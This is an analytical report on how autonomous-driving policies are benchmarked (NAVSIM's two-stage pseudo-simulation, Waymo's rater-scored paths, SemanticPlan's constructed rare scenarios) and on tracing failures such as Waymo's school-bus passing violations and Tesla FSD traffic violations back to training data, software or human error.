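The policy SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcautious driving, but this is doubtful because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the policies that moved ahead of it on Bench2Drive, and the version of Bench2Drive they used does not lower the driving score for slow driving. Another possible cause is errors that build up over a whole route, which NAVSIM cannot reveal because it scores a single four-second plan. The LaWanle tests of turns at junctions also showed that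 a high NAVSIM score does not mean that a policy can drive.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, therefore added a second stage in NAVSIM's successor. Before the test, they reconstruct each scene in three dimensions and render it from an average of 12 positions around the place where the human driver was after four seconds. The policy plans again from each of these positions. The closer a position is to the end of the policy's first plan, the more it counts:

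$$w_i = e^{-d_i^2 / (2\sigma^2)}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 0.1$$

Suppose the first plan ends exactly at one rendered position, another lies half a metre to the side, and the rest are too far away to affect the score. With distances in metres, the weights are 1 and 0.29, or 78 and 22 percent of the total. If the policy scores 0.9 from the first position but drives off the road from the second and scores 0, its second-stage score is 0.78 × 0.9 = 0.70. Multiplying this by a first-stage score of 0.9 gives 0.63. A policy therefore loses points if it cannot recover from a small error, which did not happen in the original NAVSIM.

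Cao and colleagues checked this score against closed-loop nuPlan scores for 83 planners. It explained 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 percent for the best one-stage test. Average displacement error explained almost none of it. These planners received exact positions instead of camera images, so the comparison does not test the rendered images.

A separate check suggests that the rendered images are good enough for testing. A camera-based policy scored 62.3 on the real first-stage images and 61.0 on rendered versions of them. It scored 44.2 from the displaced positions, so the change of position lowered the score far more than the rendering did.

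On the public leaderboard in March 2026, a policy that received only the car's own motion scored 14.1, and the best camera-based policy scored 54.5. PDM-Closed, which receives exact positions, led with 56.6. The test thus exposes policies that rely on the car's own motion, a shortcut that nuScenes had rewarded. Even the leading policies lose many points.

However, it covers only two four-second plans, and pedestrians do not react to the car. It also ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in the recording. This prevents unfair penalties when, for example, the driver had to cross the centre line to pass an obstacle. But if the recorded driver ran a red light, a policy that does the same is not penalised. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and do not claim that their scores predict performance on real roads.

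### Human ratings of alternative paths

Unlike path error, the rater scores in Waymo's end-to-end dataset allow for more than one acceptable path. To build the dataset, Xu and colleagues started with 6.4 million miles of logs. Automatic rules selected 0.1 percent of the logs, and human reviewers kept 30 percent of that selection, or about 0.03 percent of the total. UniUGP gives the share of the selected events as 0.003 percent, which is therefore ten times too low. At 0.03 percent, a thousand hours of ordinary driving would contain about 18 minutes of them.

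For each situation, a prediction model generates up to 64 paths, and a rater chooses three to score. Each starts with 10 points and loses two for a major fault, such as an unsafe or illegal action or a late reaction, and one for a minor fault, such as needless braking. A policy's plan gets the full score of a rated path if it is close enough to it. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, this means within one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. Beyond these limits the score falls quickly:

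$$s = s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\,r-1}$$

Here $r$ is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, sideways or lengthwise, whichever ratio is larger. A plan that is 1.2 metres to the side of a 10-rated path after three seconds scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3 at that point. If it is within the limits after five seconds, it scores 10 there, and the average is 8.2.

No plan can score less than 4, even if it turns right when every rated path turns left, which limits how much rare disasters lower a policy's average. A policy that averages 8.4 on 95 scenes and would crash in the other five still gets 8.18 overall, more than one that scores 8 on all 100. The 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe scored between 7.543 and 7.986.

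The lengthwise tolerance can also hide a collision. If the best path stops two metres short of a pedestrian, a plan that ends three metres farther on can still get full marks.

Raters also choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to react, for example by starting to brake. Xu and colleagues intended this to reduce bias from the car's past motion. But the policy receives that motion as an input, so the start of braking may partly reveal how the car should respond. The published results do not include a policy without camera input, which would show how much the past motion reveals. Some of the test cities do not appear in the training data, which limits how much a policy can benefit from having learned particular streets.

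### Constructed rare scenarios

A developer can also add rare events to recorded scenes. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) presents SemanticPlan, which has over 230 scenarios of more than 50 types. Each starts from a real nuPlan scene. The researchers add people or vehicles and give each one written instructions, such as to dash across the road for a bus. A model that reads text and images chooses their actions every two seconds, and the simulator turns these into movements.

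In the part of the test that concentrates on collisions, the planners had trained on ordinary nuPlan driving and had no practice on the new scenarios:

| Planner | Progress | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
| PDM-Closed | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| PLUTO | 0.924 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
| IDM | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
| Diffusion Planner | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |
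| UrbanDriver | 0.890 | 0.301 | 0.242 |

The planner that made the most progress had one of the lower safety scores, so a test that rewarded progress alone would have ranked it first. PDM-Closed scored above 90 on ordinary closed-loop nuPlan scenes, but its score on the new scenarios uses a different formula, so the difference between the two scores does not measure how much harder the new scenarios are.

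To save computing time in the collision part of the test, Gu and colleagues generated the added road users' movements in advance and replayed them for every planner, so a pedestrian running for a bus does not stop when the car fails to slow down. A smaller part lets the added road users react and includes situations such as a police officer directing traffic. Testing IDM took 15.1 hours on this smaller part, compared with 1.5 hours on the collision part. When the researchers checked ten types of scenario, the added road users behaved as the instructions intended 88.9 percent of the time.

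Simulated traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle may not react as people would. According to *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), existing tests of how realistically it reacts are insufficient. The farther the ego vehicle strays from its recorded path, the less the situation resembles the traffic model's training data. The simulation is therefore least reliable after the policy has made a serious mistake.

SemanticPlan also leaves out hazards that depend on appearance. It started with about 80 types of situation from its creators' driving experience and dropped those that were hard to simulate, including snow-covered roads, potholes and small debris. Even if these hazards were included, the test could not show whether a camera-based policy would notice them, because the planners receive exact positions. Because people chose the scenarios, a failure rate on SemanticPlan cannot be converted into a crash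 rate per kilometre without separate data on how often each situation occurs.

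## Tracing failures on public roads to training data

The same mistake on a public road can have different causes. Suppose a driverless car stops for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drives past while children are still getting off. Its training data may have contained too few stopped school buses. But a hand-written rule may have made the car clear the road, a parked van may have hidden the lights from its cameras, or a remote operator may have told it to continue.

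An investigator with full access to the system could separate these causes in three steps:

1. The car's logs show what the system detected, how it expected other road users to move, what path it planned and whether a person intervened.
2. The developer finds the part of the system that made the mistake and establishes whether that part is a trained network. If engineers wrote it by hand, training data did not shape it.
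3. If it is a trained network, the developer changes the training data, keeps everything else the same, retrains it, and replays the scene and others like it. If the mistake disappears, the data contributed to it.

The third step requires several training runs for each dataset, because Codevilla and colleagues found that policies trained on identical data can fail in different ways. A successful repair is weaker evidence of what caused the failure than this experiment, because a repair can work without addressing the cause. Engineers can compensate for a gap in the data by adding a rule against passing school buses, or for a poorly designed network by adding recordings of buses.

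### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state prohibits passing a stopped school bus that has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta came out of a side street next to such a bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing close to students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, gives this account in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened its investigation on 17 October.

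According to the news story *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said that the bus partly blocked the driveway and that its flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car. This suggests a problem with the sensors' line of sight, but training data could also have played a part. The bus had extended a crossing arm at its front, and a policy trained on enough examples of such arms might have waited. NHTSA's account does not cover what the car detected.

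Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

#### The fault behind the recall

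In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles, all of which it had already fixed with an update. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its driving system has features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

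If the prediction method is a trained network, its data may have contributed. For example, a network trained on few examples of buses standing still for a minute might predict that a stopped bus was about to pull out. But in its report, Waymo does not state whether the method was learned, or whether the August change involved new data, a new network or new code. The fix stopped the system from prioritizing making way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus. The documented fault is therefore a conflict between two parts of the system, which more recordings of school buses might not have resolved. The form's separate field for the cause of the defect is empty.

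The fault explains only some of the violations. Waymo's recall report linked it to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven are not among those 12. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, according to Education Week (2026). Software released on 20 August cannot have caused any that happened before that date.

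The school district doubted that the fix worked. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, complained of five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. But Waymo installed the fix gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, so the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

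Later violations are stronger evidence, because by then every affected car had the update. Another Waymo car illegally passed a bus on 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, for a total of 24. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

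#### Four hours with seven school buses

In early December, the district let Waymo use a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo brought two cars and worked there for four hours. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it was there to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions".

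This session is the clearest sign that Waymo suspected a gap in its data. Lights and stop arms can differ between makes of bus, and a network trained mostly on some makes might miss the signals on others. But Waymo could have used the recordings only to test its software. A session in a parking lot would also help little with situations that depend on traffic, such as a bus half hidden behind other vehicles.

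The district's head of transportation told Ekbatani that "another two or three violations" followed the session. These violations do not show that the new data failed to help, because Waymo would have had to label it, retrain a network, test the result and install it before the data could affect how the cars drove. In January, the company was still reviewing what it had collected. To judge the effect of the data, an investigator would need to know which software each car was running and whether Waymo had trained that version on the new recordings.

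#### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The violation on 12 January has the best-documented cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop.

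The immediate cause was therefore a human error, and retraining the driving policy would not correct the assistant's answer. Training data may help explain why the car asked. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A system that recognised these signals reliably might not have needed to ask. But Waymo may have designed its cars to ask in such situations regardless of the system's confidence. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not settle this.

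Austin's school district has issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles that passed its buses, so recordings of ordinary drivers there would contain illegal passes that a policy trained on them could copy. The published evidence does not suggest that Waymo's cars learned the behaviour this way.

#### Did the cars fail to learn?

By March 2026, the district had issued 25 tickets to Waymo. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". He had told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 percent of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket.

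This comparison treats a whole fleet as one driver. Suppose a person meets 10 stopped school buses in a semester, Waymo's fleet meets 10,000, and both pass illegally once in 1,000 encounters. The fleet would get about 10 tickets. About 99 percent of the people who got one ticket would not get a second, even if none changed their driving. A fair comparison needs the number of encounters, which NHTSA requested from Waymo in December 2025. Pickford's complaint is still partly reasonable, because cars that share the same software can all repeat a fault until the developer corrects it.

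#### The new query and Waymo's safety record

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after Waymo completed its software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how the rate changed.

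Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and cameras and police officers may miss some violations.

Waymo also says its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do, and it reported no collisions from the fault behind the recall. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, but that incident does not appear to have involved a school bus. A low overall crash rate is good evidence about ordinary driving but provides little evidence about how the cars behave around stopped school buses, because they encounter them relatively rarely.

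### Tesla's traffic violations

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas equipped with FSD. The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reposted wire story. By December, it had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under a federal crash-reporting order and four media reports, which it listed in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla. These complaints and reports alleged that cars had run red lights, entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic and driven straight on from turn-only lanes.

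Training data could cause each of these violations. A policy might drive straight on from a turn-only lane because its training data had few examples of that lane marking, or because it copied drivers who use the lane to skip a queue. But an outdated map or glare that hid the marking from the cameras could also cause the mistake.

The information NHTSA requested could narrow down the cause. For each crash, the agency asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must show how the system classified signals and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. If the system classified a red light as green, an investigator would look at the camera images and the data used to train the detector. If it classified the light as red and still planned to cross, the fault probably lies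 in planning.

This distinction is less reliable for an end-to-end network. One output may give the colour of the light and another the planned path, and the path need not depend on the colour output. A correct colour in the log would then show that the network could recognise the light, but not that it used the colour to drive.

NHTSA is also reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three video links. A video could show that a car was speeding, but not whether it missed the sign, misjudged when the lower limit applied or copied human drivers.

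The public learns even less about many crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found federal records of three more fatal crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was reportedly active, but the published records are redacted.

#### How Tesla chose what to label

In May 2026, Reuters published interviews with nine former Tesla data labellers and a former engineer. The labellers annotated video of good and bad driving and reported problems to engineers. Five of them described teams that worked specifically on FSD's difficulty recognising school buses. Three described another team that reviewed near misses with pedestrians.

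Four former employees told Reuters that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project followed a video in which light reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Another, on railway crossings, followed news reports that Teslas had failed to stop at them. Five employees said clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and managers treated as a low priority. With these priorities, a driving habit could remain in the training data even after labellers had noticed it.

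Curating data in response to publicity favours faults that people are likely to film and post. A fault that occurs in crowded cities is more likely to appear online and lead to a labelling project than an equally dangerous one that occurs on empty rural roads at night. Tesla may also have less visible ways of finding faults, and the interviews do not show what share of its data came from reactive projects.

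Tesla also concentrated its data on particular places. According to the former employees, its staff spent months before the June 2025 launch filming and annotating the area of Austin where its robotaxis would operate. The labelling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch. One former employee said the cars were trained for specific manoeuvres on particular streets. If so, a good record there is weak evidence of how the cars would drive elsewhere, as is any test in places where a policy has trained.

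Reuters did not see the videos described in these accounts, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. The labellers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, which probably included far more failures than ordinary driving does. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of how Tesla set priorities than of how often FSD fails. Two of them said that each new version improved some behaviours and made others worse. A change in the mix of data could cause this, but so could a change to the network or its training.

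#### Tesla's disputed safety figures

In July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. Reuters found that the company had compared crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. The figure for human drivers therefore included many crashes too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan and former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation using only airbag crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot travelled about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle.

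Benedetti did not conclude that FSD was three times safer, because other problems remained:

- Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and US vehicles 12.8 years. Newer cars of most makes have more safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.
- Tesla counts a crash if FSD was active within five seconds beforehand, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- People use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are less common, and can switch it off when a situation looks difficult.
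- These figures, like those in Tesla's European application, measure the system together with its supervising driver.

The choice of roads alone can produce a large difference in crash rates. Suppose every driver and every system has one crash per million miles on highways and four on city streets. If people drive half their miles on each, they average 2.5 crashes per million miles. A system that drives 90 percent of its miles on highways averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. Its crash rate would be about half that of people, even though it is no safer on either kind of road.

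Tesla removed Autopilot from its calculation in November 2025 and now claims that FSD is seven times safer than the average driver. According to Reuters, Tesla still uses the mismatched crash definitions. If those definitions inflate the new figure by the same factor of about three, the corrected figure would be a little over two. The comparison in the European application at least avoids the difference in vehicle age, because its human drivers were also driving Teslas.

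Waymo's figures are easier to interpret. Its cars drive without a supervising human on board, and its researchers compare them with human drivers in the same areas, adjust for road type and publish in peer-reviewed journals. However, neither company's crash rate shows what caused a failure.

### Records that would make tracing possible

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version involved in each school-bus incident, the car's planned path, the paths it predicted for other road users, and any video of remote assistance. NHTSA also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020, with the reasons. Full answers could complete the first two steps of an investigation.

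None of the numbered requests to Waymo or Tesla mentions training data. Both letters define the system to include "data", so a thorough answer about design changes could cover training data. But a company could also describe a new version without explaining which recordings had changed.

For the third step, a developer would need to keep three kinds of record:

- **Origin:** when and where each recording was made, with which sensors and software, and who or what was driving. An investigator could then find, for example, every recording from a faulty sensor or an older policy.
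- **Coverage:** how many examples the data contains of each situation, in enough detail to be useful. A total for "school buses" could hide the fact that nearly all of them were moving, or that none had its stop arm partly hidden.
- **Changes:** which recordings, labels and weights differ between two software versions, along with the changes to the network and code.

The developer would also have to keep the old data and software. Suppose a new release passes school buses more often, and both the data and the software have changed. The developer could train all four combinations several times and replay the same 1,000 encounters with stopped buses. The average number of illegal passes might be:

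| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old network and code | 2 | 3 |
| New network and code | 20 | 21 |

Here the new network and code caused nearly all of the increase. If the 20 and the 3 were swapped, the new data would have caused it. If the four numbers were 2, 2, 2 and 20, the increase would appear only when the new data and the new software were combined. Waymo's recall involved a similar interaction, since the older feature for priority vehicles caused this fault only after the prediction method changed. A developer who had kept only the newest data could fill in only the right-hand column, and could not tell whether the old data would have prevented the failures.
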